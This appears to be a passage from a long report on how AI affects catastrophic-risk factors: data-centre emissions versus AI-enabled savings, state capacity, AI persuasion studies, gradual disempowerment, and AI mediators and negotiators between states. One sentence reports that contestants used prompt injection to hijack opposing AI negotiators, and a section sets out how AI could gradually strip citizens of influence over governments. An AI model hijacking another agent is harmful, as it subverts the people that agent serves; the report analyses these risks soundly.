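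This history is a good reason to study extreme warming but a weak guide to its probability, because the societies that collapsed couldn't import grain from another continent. The two positions also overlap, because Ord's 1 in 1,000 was mostly an allowance for some mechanism that science had missed, and Kemp and colleagues want researchers to look for such mechanisms.

Climate change probably matters more as a stress that makes other dangers worse, as Ord also suspected. Kemp and colleagues warn of "breadbasket failures", in which harvests fail in the world's most productive farming regions at the same time, and of new disease outbreaks as people and wildlife move. Food shortages could also drive people across borders and make governments less willing to compromise in other disputes.

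Converting AI's effects on emissions into warming makes them easier to compare. The IPCC's best estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C.

### How much do data centres emit?

The figures below come mainly from two International Energy Agency (IEA) reports, *Energy and AI* (2025) and *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The IEA, which advises governments on energy, estimates the electricity use of all data centres, including those that store email and stream films.

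| Year | Electricity use | Share of world electricity | Emissions | Share of CO2 from burning fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | 1.5% | 180 million tonnes | 0.5% |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 1.7% | about 210 million tonnes | about 0.6% |
| 2030 (projected) | about 945 TWh | about 3% | about 320 million tonnes | about 1% |

The 2025 share is based on a world total of 28,600 TWh, reported in Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). The 2025 emissions are estimated using the 2024 mix of power sources. The IEA has since raised its 2030 projection to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

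Data centres are projected to use 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) mistakenly gives this as 3 per cent of global energy. Electricity supplies about 23 per cent of the energy people use, so data centres' share of all energy would be under 1 per cent.

Emissions depend heavily on the power source. A coal plant emits roughly 1,000 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and a gas plant roughly 400, while wind, solar and nuclear plants emit almost nothing as they run. Generating 945 TWh a year would therefore emit about 945 million tonnes if it all came from coal and about 380 million if it all came from gas.

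The electricity mix for data centres varies a lot between countries. By 2030, the IEA expects gas to supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for American data centres, coal about half for China's AI data centres, and renewables about 70 per cent in the European Union, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. By August 2026, American developers had planned about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants linked to data centres. If they built them all and ran them half the time, the plants would emit about 315 million tonnes a year. That is close to the 350 million that the IEA projects for all data centres worldwide in 2035, so the IEA evidently expects developers to build far less than they have planned.

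Technology companies also sign contracts for renewable electricity equal to almost half of what data centres now consume. These contracts reduce emissions only if they lead someone to build a wind or solar farm that would not otherwise exist. If the farm would have existed anyway, the customers who would have bought its electricity have to find another source, possibly gas or coal.

AI's energy use has kept growing even though the energy needed for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year. This is because people use AI more, and tasks such as making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

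Even so, emissions of 350 million tonnes a year for 25 years would total just under 9 billion tonnes, enough to warm the world by about 0.004°C.

### How much could AI save?

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives the most optimistic detailed estimate. It calculates that by 2035 AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year in three sectors that together produce nearly half of global emissions. CO2-equivalent counts methane and other gases by their warming effect.

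| Sector | Yearly saving by 2035 (billion tonnes) | Assumed effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Solar and wind farms produce up to 20% more from the same equipment |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Alternative proteins take 18–50% of the market, compared with 8–14% without AI |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | People share more journeys, and adoption of electric vehicles is 25–28 percentage points higher |

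Stern and colleagues assume that a new product spreads along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly as ordinary buyers adopt it, then slowly again as the market fills up. They rate each product on a five-point scale for affordability, attractiveness and accessibility, using expert opinion to help weight the ratings. Each of the 125 combinations of ratings corresponds to a market share. They then judge how far AI could improve the ratings by 2035 and calculate the resulting change in market share and emissions. For example, if AI helps scientists find proteins that taste more like meat, meat alternatives become more attractive and more people buy them.

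The sector figures add up to the stated total, but the food estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed market share. Meat and dairy emitted 8.7 billion tonnes in 2023. Raising the market share of alternatives from 14 to 50 per cent would save about 3.1 billion tonnes if the alternatives emitted nothing, close to the 3.0 billion that Stern and colleagues give. So more than half of their highest total depends on people replacing half the world's meat and dairy by 2035, which seems very unlikely.

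The power estimate is also ambitious. If the extra solar and wind electricity replaced an even mix of coal and gas, saving 1.8 billion tonnes would take about 2,600 TWh, or 9 per cent of the electricity the world used in 2025. AI can't increase the amount of sun or wind, so much of the gain has to come from grids that waste less of what solar and wind farms already produce. In Chile, an AI forecasting model up to 15 per cent more accurate than the previous industry standard has helped the grid use more wind power. But the IEA says that most successes so far are individual projects rather than changes to whole systems.

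Stern and colleagues criticise technology companies and their consultants for keeping some of the methods behind earlier estimates private. The team's own data are not public either, because Systemiq, where several of them work, treats the data as sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the result.

The IEA's *AI and climate change* gives a more cautious estimate, a cut in emissions of 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. It covers industry, transport and buildings, and counts only AI applications that already exist. Even this cut would require widespread adoption, and the IEA sees "currently no momentum" that would ensure it. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest barrier to adopting AI. Regulation can also discourage adoption, because many utilities earn an approved return on physical equipment and so have less reason to spend money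 on software that does the same job.

### Do the savings outweigh the emissions?

If data centres emit 350 million tonnes in 2035, AI would offset this by achieving a quarter of the savings the IEA considers possible, or about a tenth of Stern and colleagues' lower figure, which seems achievable. Stern and colleagues use a higher range for data centre emissions, 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, and still find that the savings exceed them. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* makes this result conditional on people applying AI effectively in the areas that matter most.

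However, the savings and the emissions come largely from different systems. Large general-purpose models drive most of the growth in data centres' electricity use, while the tools that balance grids or control heating are usually small, specialised models that use far less energy. The world could therefore have many of the savings without most of the new data centres. The two kinds of system aren't fully separate, since engineers use techniques from large models to build specialised ones, and scientists increasingly use chat models in energy research.

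Either way, AI's effect on temperature would be modest. If the emissions savings that Stern and colleagues estimate continued for 25 years, they would total 80 to 135 billion tonnes and avoid roughly 0.04 to 0.06°C of warming.

### Rebound effects and oil and gas

When a technology makes something cheaper or easier, people often use more of it. If AI reduces a car's fuel use per kilometre by 10 per cent, an 11 per cent increase in driving cancels the saving. The IEA warns that driverless cars could have this effect by drawing people away from buses and trains. Stern and colleagues leave such rebound effects out of their calculation, but suggest that some could help, for instance if people used the saved energy to capture carbon.

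They also leave out AI's effect on industries with high emissions. Oil and gas companies adopted AI early, and use it to judge where to drill, automate production and find methane leaks. Finding leaks reduces emissions, but cheaper extraction can increase consumption. The world uses about 100 million barrels of oil a day, and burning a barrel emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If AI raised oil consumption by 1 per cent, emissions would grow by about 155 million tonnes a year, nearly half the emissions projected for data centres in 2035.

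### Growth and clean-energy research

AI could also affect emissions by speeding up economic growth. The IEA used modelling by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which AI raises world output in 2035 by 1.3 to 3.8 per cent. The table compares the resulting energy demand, in exajoules (EJ), with the other effects the IEA estimates for that year. The world now uses about 450 EJ a year.

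| Effect in 2035 | Size |
|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 2.5 to 6 EJ |
| Extra energy demand from faster growth | 6 to 19 EJ |
| Savings from existing AI applications, if widely adopted | up to 13.5 EJ |

The IEA does not add up the effects of data centres, savings from AI and faster growth because it is much more confident about the first than the other two. But the ranges suggest that faster growth could matter more than the electricity AI uses, and could cancel out the savings.

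The OECD's scenarios also involve much less change than a century of technological progress in a decade, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider likely. Since 2000 the world economy has grown by 3.3 per cent a year and energy demand by 1.9 per cent. At that rate, energy demand would grow more than sixfold in a century. If even part of that increase came within a decade and fossil fuels supplied it, the extra emissions would far exceed any of the savings above.

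By speeding up research, AI could also make clean energy cheap enough to replace fossil fuels sooner. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. AI is well suited to some of this work. At one American laboratory, it predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the standard method, and one candidate could reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70 per cent.

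As with Covid vaccines, though, discovery may be a small part of the delay. The IEA says that bringing a new energy product to market is often harder than discovering it. Solar farms with better panels, for example, would still have to connect to the grid. New transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large electricity users are waiting for grid connections, according to Infobae.

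Burning fuel now emits about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If emissions fell to zero in a straight line and AI helped them get there ten years sooner, that would avoid 175 billion tonnes, or about 0.08°C of warming. If AI-driven growth instead kept emissions 50 per cent above today's level for 25 years, it would add about 440 billion tonnes, or 0.2°C. Governments can influence the outcome, for example through carbon prices and faster permits for power lines. In the IEA's analysis, energy policies and technologies affect energy demand much more than an economic boost from AI does.

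### Adapting to warming

AI can also reduce the harm from a given amount of warming. Google's FloodHub forecasts floods up to five days ahead and sends alerts in more than 80 countries. Stern and colleagues estimate that floods cause about $50 billion in damage a year and suggest that such warnings allow people to avoid it. That is too optimistic, because a warning can save people and some of their belongings but usually not their houses or crops.

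Adaptation may still matter more for existential risk than the small changes in temperature calculated above, because much of the risk comes from strain on governments and food supplies. A government that can predict a bad harvest has time to buy grain before prices rise, though forecasts help less in countries that can't afford to act on them.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. American government advisers raised the idea in 1965, and *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) finds little doubt that it is already technically possible. Its effects on living things are much less certain. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) warns that geoengineering could help some regions at the expense of others and weaken efforts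 to cut emissions. If spraying stopped suddenly, much of the warming it had hidden would return within years, an effect researchers call termination shock.

*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* encourages AI researchers to help solve the technical problems of cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the atmosphere. Better models could predict how spraying would change rainfall in each region, and might show that a plan was too dangerous before anyone tried it.

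The same research could tempt one country to act alone. Suppose that spraying would cost a government 10 units and bring it benefits worth 15 if it worked, while harming other countries by 30. If the government sees an even chance of success, its expected benefit is 7.5, less than the cost, so it has no reason to start. If AI models raise its confidence to 80 per cent, the expected benefit becomes 12 and spraying looks worthwhile, although the harm to others is no smaller. The government might still hold back if its neighbours could also use the models to tell who was to blame for a drought.

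*Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) notes that one state could deploy cooling technology by itself despite the risks, and that international bodies could struggle to decide quickly enough in an emergency. Other states might respond by trying to counteract the cooling. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) proposes technical building blocks that several states could use to coordinate spraying, but they would first have to agree that anyone should spray.

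## Does AI strengthen or weaken the capacity of states?

In a catastrophe, state capacity is the ability to notice the danger, decide what to do, act on a large scale and keep the public's consent. Consent matters because no police force can make a whole population stay at home or accept a vaccine. AI could help officials with each of these tasks, but it could also weaken the staff, agencies and public trust they rely on.

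### How did rich countries differ during Covid?

The table compares pairs of rich democracies on each task.

| Task | Stronger performance | Weaker performance |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | South Korea approved a commercial test on 4 February 2020 and tested tens of thousands of people that month | The United States sent its laboratories faulty test kits and tested far fewer people |
| Deciding | Denmark announced a lockdown on 11 March 2020, before its first death | Britain announced one on 23 March, after more than 300 deaths |
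| Acting at scale | Britain had vaccinated more than 9 million people by the end of January 2021 | France, with a similar population, had vaccinated about 1.5 million |
| Keeping public consent | About four in five Danes had had two vaccine doses by February 2022 | Fewer than two in three Americans had |

Some of these gaps had several causes. France, for example, bought its vaccines through the European Union, which approved them later than Britain did. But Britain's slow lockdown and fast vaccination show that a state can be bad at one task and good at another. Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter?* likewise argues that capacity varies between functions and over time, so a country has no single level of it.

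Comparisons of many countries are harder to interpret. According to *COVID-19 and the state*, wealthier countries with stronger institutions suffered the most cases and deaths in the first year, but more effective states did better after adjusting for other differences. Age is probably one of these differences, since Covid was much deadlier for old people and rich countries have older populations. *The impact of social cohesion and risk communication on excess mortality*, which covers 213 countries, concludes that the usual tools for rating a country's preparedness failed to predict how it would fare.

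Trust seems to have mattered more. LSE's *When we talk about state capacity to deal with COVID* (2022) reports that rich democracies where people trusted one another had markedly fewer excess deaths. This is a correlation, and those countries also tend to have generous welfare systems. Knutsen and Kolvani argue that democracy and state capacity work best together, both in limiting deaths and in reporting them honestly.

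### Warnings and forecasts

Weather forecasting offers some of the clearest measured gains from AI. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) found that Google DeepMind's GenCast was more accurate than the leading European forecasting system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures and produced a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes. Europe's main forecasting centre began running its own AI model alongside its traditional one in February 2025. The evidence for AI outbreak warnings is much weaker. HealthMap's alert about Wuhan, for example, was vague.

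An earlier warning shortens only the first stage of a response. Suppose officials take 10 days to notice an outbreak, 10 to decide what to do and 20 to organise it. If AI halves the time they take to notice, the total falls from 40 days to 35.

AI might also help officials choose between options by forecasting the results of each. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores predictions by the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best AI model scored about 0.10, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, scored about 0.08. The institute expected models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

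Better forecasts may not make governments decide faster, though. When Denmark locked down, British ministers could also see hospitals filling up in Italy, but chose to wait.

### Trials of AI assistants

The British government has run some of the largest trials of AI in office work. All three trials in the table used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts documents, summarises emails and takes meeting notes.

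| Trial | Size | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 departments and agencies | 20,000 staff | Three months, late 2024 | Staff reported saving 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 staff | Six months, to March 2025 | 19 minutes a day saved |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences | Three months, from late 2024 | No conclusive evidence that time saved raised productivity |

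The first row comes from IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*, and GeekWire reports that users estimated the 26 minutes themselves. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reports the second result. The third trial's size comes from Thomas and Woolgar (2025), in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*, and its result from Resultsense (2025). Resultsense also attributes the 26 minutes to DBT, while others report that figure for the larger trial, so it may have confused the two.

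Microsoft says the 26 minutes would be "a significant productivity boost" if the whole public workforce used the tool. This would be true if the estimate were accurate and staff used the time well. Twenty-six minutes is about 6 per cent of a working day, so 20,000 people would free up the equivalent of about 1,170 full-time staff. But people judge their own time savings badly. In the 2025 study by Becker and colleagues, the programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. The business department's evaluation also gives little reason to assume that staff do more work in the time they save.

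These trials provide even less evidence about emergencies. The pensions department's trial focused on central-office staff, but a crisis mostly strains the people who answer calls, pay claims and visit homes.

### From information to action

Governments mostly use AI to gather and interpret information. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) reports that the US government's 2023 inventory listed more than 1,000 uses of AI, most of which produced data, simplified it or supported human decisions, leaving people to act on the results.

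A field test that Bullock and colleagues cite shows that a government can fail to act effectively on accurate information. *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala et al., 2024) evaluated software that helped an Indian tax department find bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that some of the firms it flagged didn't exist, but the department had no clear process for following up such cases, so its response was slow and inconsistent.

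During Covid, Togo's government had no register of poor households, so it used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records to decide who should receive emergency payments. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 per cent fewer people than the location-based alternatives the government was considering, but 9 to 35 per cent more than a full register would have. AI partly made up for the missing register, and mobile payments let officials act on the results immediately.

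Automation can also direct a state's effort at the wrong people. Bullock and colleagues describe an American tax system that automatically starts audits of people claiming a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for its rules to handle. This contributes to high audit rates for Black single mothers. They think more capable AI could consider people's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich, but nobody has yet shown this at scale.

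### How AI could weaken government

AI helps people who write to governments as well as the officials who reply. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 applications a week and can process 1,100. If AI makes applications so easy to write that 1,500 arrive, the backlog grows by 400 a week. If AI assistants also save each official 26 minutes a day, the agency can process about 1,170, and the backlog still grows by about 330. After a disaster, relief claims could pile up the same way, and officials would also have to identify the fraudulent ones. Agencies could use AI to sort submissions, but they would have to buy it, test it and take responsibility for its mistakes.

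Buying AI from a few companies creates other problems. A supplier can raise prices, withdraw a model or suffer a failure that affects many departments at once. Bullock and colleagues warn that if many agencies use the same model, one flaw could lead to bad decisions across the whole government, and the usual office-by-office oversight might not catch the problem.

Expertise may move from governments to AI companies, which can pay specialists far more than a ministry can. A government that can't judge an AI system has to rely on the developer's account of what it does. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can keep some of this expertise, at least for testing.

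Officials may also lose skills they stop using. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, the share of patients in whom they found growths fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so other factors may have contributed, but the drop is large enough to concern anyone who might have to work without the software. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people and firms will also invest less in learning skills they expect AI to replace.

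Finally, badly designed automation can damage trust in government. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of risk-scoring software that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Trust is already low, with only four in ten people in OECD countries trusting their national government, according to a 2024 OECD figure cited by the Economics Observatory.

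### Can AI win the public over?

Earlier experiments found that AI can change voters' minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises studies in which chatbots persuaded people mainly with relevant facts, while evidence on whether tailoring messages to each person helps was mixed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people more effectively than skilled human persuaders.

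Four preregistered experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

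| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage was volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and averaged 294 words per reply, compared with about 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

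In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and most people would probably not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot that contacted them.

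These results suggest that AI may be most useful to a health agency just before people make a decision. A chatbot could answer a parent's questions at any hour and book a vaccination in the same conversation, before the effect wore off. But Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether AI can persuade people to follow health advice, and they note that people may respond better to a doctor they already trust.

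Reach matters as much as persuasiveness. If a chatbot moves people by 13 points but only 1 per cent of the public talks to it, average opinion would shift by 0.13 points. A broadcast that moves people by 1 point and reaches half the public would shift it by 0.5 points.

The outlook for disinformation is worse, because inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants' suspicion that their partner was lying was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. A health agency has to check what it publishes, while someone spreading rumours can produce claims as fast as the model writes them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies that build the models could also gain power, since they can decide which positions the models will argue for. A government that uses these models to reach its citizens during an epidemic might then depend on a supplier's rules.

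### Too much state or too little

Bullock and colleagues try to explain how AI could make states both too strong and too weak. They start from the "narrow corridor", the idea of economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that liberty survives only where the state and society are roughly balanced in power. A state too weak to keep order or provide services is an "absent Leviathan", and one strong enough to crush opposition is a "despotic Leviathan".

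*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score countries over time. It gives some of the book's examples: Britain and the United States are in the corridor, China and Iran have despotic states, and the state in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is absent. Its scores should be treated with caution, because the study describes Congolese state power as peaking under Mobutu and collapsing around independence in 1960, although Mobutu took power in 1965.

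AI could push a state towards despotism by making surveillance cheaper. A government can regulate only what it can measure, and AI can analyse every camera feed instead of a few minutes of footage after a crime. Bullock and colleagues expect governments to enforce existing rules more strictly as a result. Their example is Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll through empty junctions instead of stopping. Regulators made Tesla recall it in 2022, although police rarely punish people for the same thing. Applying every law this strictly would be oppressive, because lawmakers often rely on officials to overlook trivial offences.

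AI could also push a state towards incapacity if citizens, companies and criminals adopt it faster than governments do. They could use it to hide money, invent identities or organise against the state, and officials might be unable to follow the activity of billions of AI agents. Which way a country moves therefore depends partly on who gets capable AI first. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology, human oversight of automated decisions and new ways for citizens to take part in government. Their argument is about AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of mental work, and they support it with examples and reasoning rather than measurements.

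Both absent and despotic states are dangerous in a catastrophe. An absent state can't trace infections or enforce DNA screening, while a despotic one may act quickly but suppress the information it needs. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new disease. Within weeks the government had locked down the city and built a hospital there in about ten days. Better surveillance would have helped officials silence him as much as it would have helped them find the sick.

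### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger that doesn't require any AI system to rebel. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need workers to tax, soldiers and police to follow orders, and officials to apply the law. If AI did most of this work, voting might continue, but governments would have less reason to care about the result.

Kulveit and colleagues' closest existing example is the rentier state, a government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. It doesn't depend much on taxing its people, so it can ignore them and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue. They expect rivalry between countries to speed up the change, because a government that keeps humans in charge of defence or economic planning may fall behind one that doesn't.

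The comparison has limits. Norway has remained a strong democracy despite large oil revenues, which suggests that institutions established before the money arrives can survive it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios including this one and Kasirzadeh's, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while governments still needed people, citizens would keep much of their influence. Carvalho (2025) treats a related outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as unlikely but very bad.

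Replacing people with software also weakens a check on catastrophic orders. If an order to use a biological weapon has to pass through ten people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 40 per cent. If software that always obeys replaces eight of them, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Petrov's judgement in 1983 was this kind of check. The same people can obstruct good orders, such as an evacuation, so a leader could sincerely describe replacing them as an increase in state capacity.

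### Is a stronger state always safer?

Only a capable state could have run a secret biological weapons programme as large as the Soviet Union's. State capacity can therefore be a risk factor as well as a security factor, depending on how the government uses it.

Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance per decade of a disastrous epidemic from outside, and its own weapons programme adds 0.5 points. AI then improves its whole administration. Better surveillance and vaccine delivery halve the outside risk to 1 per cent, but better laboratories and management triple the risk from the programme to 1.5. The total is still 2.5 per cent, although the country is much more capable. Other countries may be worse off, because the programme threatens them too and they get little benefit from the vaccine delivery.

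The more useful question is which state abilities AI improves. Weather warnings, disease surveillance and reliable payments protect people under almost any government. Weapons research, mass surveillance and automated policing are much more dangerous when a few leaders whom nobody can remove control them. Mass surveillance is the hardest case, because the preventive policing that Bostrom discusses depends on it, but it would be safe only if courts, journalists and voters could still restrain the people using it.

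## Does AI help or hinder cooperation between states?

A capable government can prepare its own hospitals for a pandemic, but it needs agreements with other countries to close their weapons laboratories or cut their emissions. States often fail to reach such agreements even when everyone would gain. AI could remove some of the obstacles, but it could also add new ones by giving rivals something else to compete over.

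### Why agreements on shared dangers fail

The best-known obstacle to cooperation is free-riding. Suppose that cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, $20 of it in that country. The world gains $150 overall, but the country loses $30, so it does better by leaving the cuts to others.

States also hide information. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war is costly, some bargain should always suit both sides better than fighting. They may fail to find it because each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both.

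Fearon's other main explanation is that states can't commit themselves to keeping their promises. No court can force a great power to keep a promise that no longer suits it, so its rivals distrust the promise from the start. Even a state that means to keep an agreement may doubt that the others are complying, because they could cheat in secret.

The table matches each obstacle to tools that AI might supply. Most of these tools are proposals in Forethought's report on applications for existential security.

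| Obstacle | Example | What AI might supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Emissions cuts | Shared forecasts of the damage; cheaper ways to prevent it | A reason to pay for other countries' benefits |
| Private information | The least a government would accept | Negotiation aids that compare confidential positions | A reason to enter the true position |
| Inability to commit | Limits on future arsenals | Devices that carry out agreed penalties automatically | A way to stop a state from ignoring the device |
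| Distrust of compliance | Secret tests or laboratories | Treaty monitoring; inspection that reveals only compliance | Willingness to punish cheats |

### Could shared forecasts reduce free-riding?

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment on how uncertainty in forecasts affects cooperation. Groups of players could pay to avert a simulated catastrophe, which struck if their combined payments fell short of a threshold. When the players knew the threshold, most groups paid enough. When they knew only that it lay within a wide range, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made much less difference.

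When players know the threshold for a disaster, they have a stronger reason to cooperate, because if everyone else contributes their share, one player who holds back brings the disaster on the whole group, including themselves. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that reducing uncertainty about the threshold helped only once it fell below a certain level. AI climate models might therefore do little for cooperation until they can locate a tipping point quite precisely, which is much harder than forecasting next week's weather.

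Governments must also accept the forecast. They have had a shared scientific adviser on climate, the IPCC, since 1988, but at the UN climate summit in November 2026 (COP31), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, still had to warn countries against undermining it.

AI might help more by lowering the costs. If better technology cut the price of avoiding a tonne of emissions from $50 to $15, the country in the example would act alone to save its $20. This would reduce the danger by making an agreement less necessary.

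### Experiments with AI mediators

The best-known experiments on whether AI can help people agree involved ordinary British people, not diplomats. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports experiments with 5,734 people on a system called the Habermas Machine.

Participants in small groups privately wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used a voting rule to choose the draft most acceptable to the group. Members criticised the winning draft and the system revised it, without members needing to talk to one another.

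The participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. Afterwards, agreement within groups had risen by about eight percentage points. The researchers also replicated the main findings in an online assembly that reflected the British population. But the human mediators were other participants, paid a bonus for writing good statements, so a professional mediator might have done better than the AI.

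Later projects were closer to politics. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, early in 2025, nearly 8,000 residents cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas for their area's future. Organisers used AI tools from Google's Jigsaw unit to analyse the results. At least 80 per cent of voters agreed on more than half of the ideas. The project shows that AI can help to summarise a very large consultation, but it is weaker evidence that AI creates agreement, since many of the ideas were probably popular to begin with.

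Konya and colleagues worked on a much harder conflict in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025). During the war in Gaza, 138 peacebuilders took part in a process that used language models to draft shared statements, including demands to world leaders. Every final statement won the support of at least 84 per cent of participants on each side. The participants had already chosen to work for peace, and the leaders they addressed had no obligation to listen, but the result suggests that the method can help people find agreement even during a war.

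### Experiments with AI negotiators

An AI negotiator bargains for one side instead of helping both. Meta's Cicero (2022), an early success, played 40 online games against people in Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen further games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) and found that Cicero won through tactics and was much weaker at persuading people.

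Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, including how often they reached a deal, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, text meant to hijack the opposing model. A foreign ministry using AI negotiators would have to assume its rivals would try the same.

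*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested a problem that neither of the previous two studies covered. Groups of language models had to manage a shared resource that everyone is tempted to overuse, such as a lake full of fish. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Newer models may well do better, but this result is a reason not to assume that AI delegates would avoid free-riding.

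### How far are citizens' panels from treaty talks?

Diplomats can't change their minds as freely as members of a citizens' panel can, because they must follow instructions. They can't accept a text that their government will reject, even if an AI has worded it well.

Treaty texts also bind people, so their wording is part of the dispute. Hindustan Times' *Square brackets and sleepless nights* explains that climate negotiators put disputed passages in square brackets, and that an early draft can contain hundreds. "Shall" creates a legal obligation, while "should" only recommends. A mediator who finds a vaguer word that everyone can accept may remove the obligation that made the agreement worth having.

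Agreement is also harder to reach among many parties. Tessler's system was designed to find statements that respected the majority while including dissenters, but UN climate talks proceed by consensus, so a few determined countries can block a text. If each of 190 countries had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a draft, all would accept it only about 15 per cent of the time. Countries therefore bargain in blocs. Ten blocs, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting, would all agree about 35 per cent of the time.

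AI could still help delegations with their workload. A climate summit has more than 100 agenda items, too many for a small country's delegation to follow. The Irish Times' *AI arrives at Cop31 as both climate ally and climate problem* (2026) describes an app that assesses countries' submissions, rates the strength of their language and groups them by "areas of alignment". It also warns that an app's unknown designers could nudge countries into alliances or opposing camps. Small delegations have the most to gain from such a tool, but because they can't read everything themselves, they are also the least likely to notice any bias in it.

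### Can machines enforce or check an agreement?

A treaty could use AI to penalise violations automatically and so strengthen weak promises, but governments could ignore the AI's rulings as easily as legal ones. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal had this problem with an automatic penalty that did not involve AI. If a participant complained that Iran was breaking the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism in August 2025 and the sanctions formally returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

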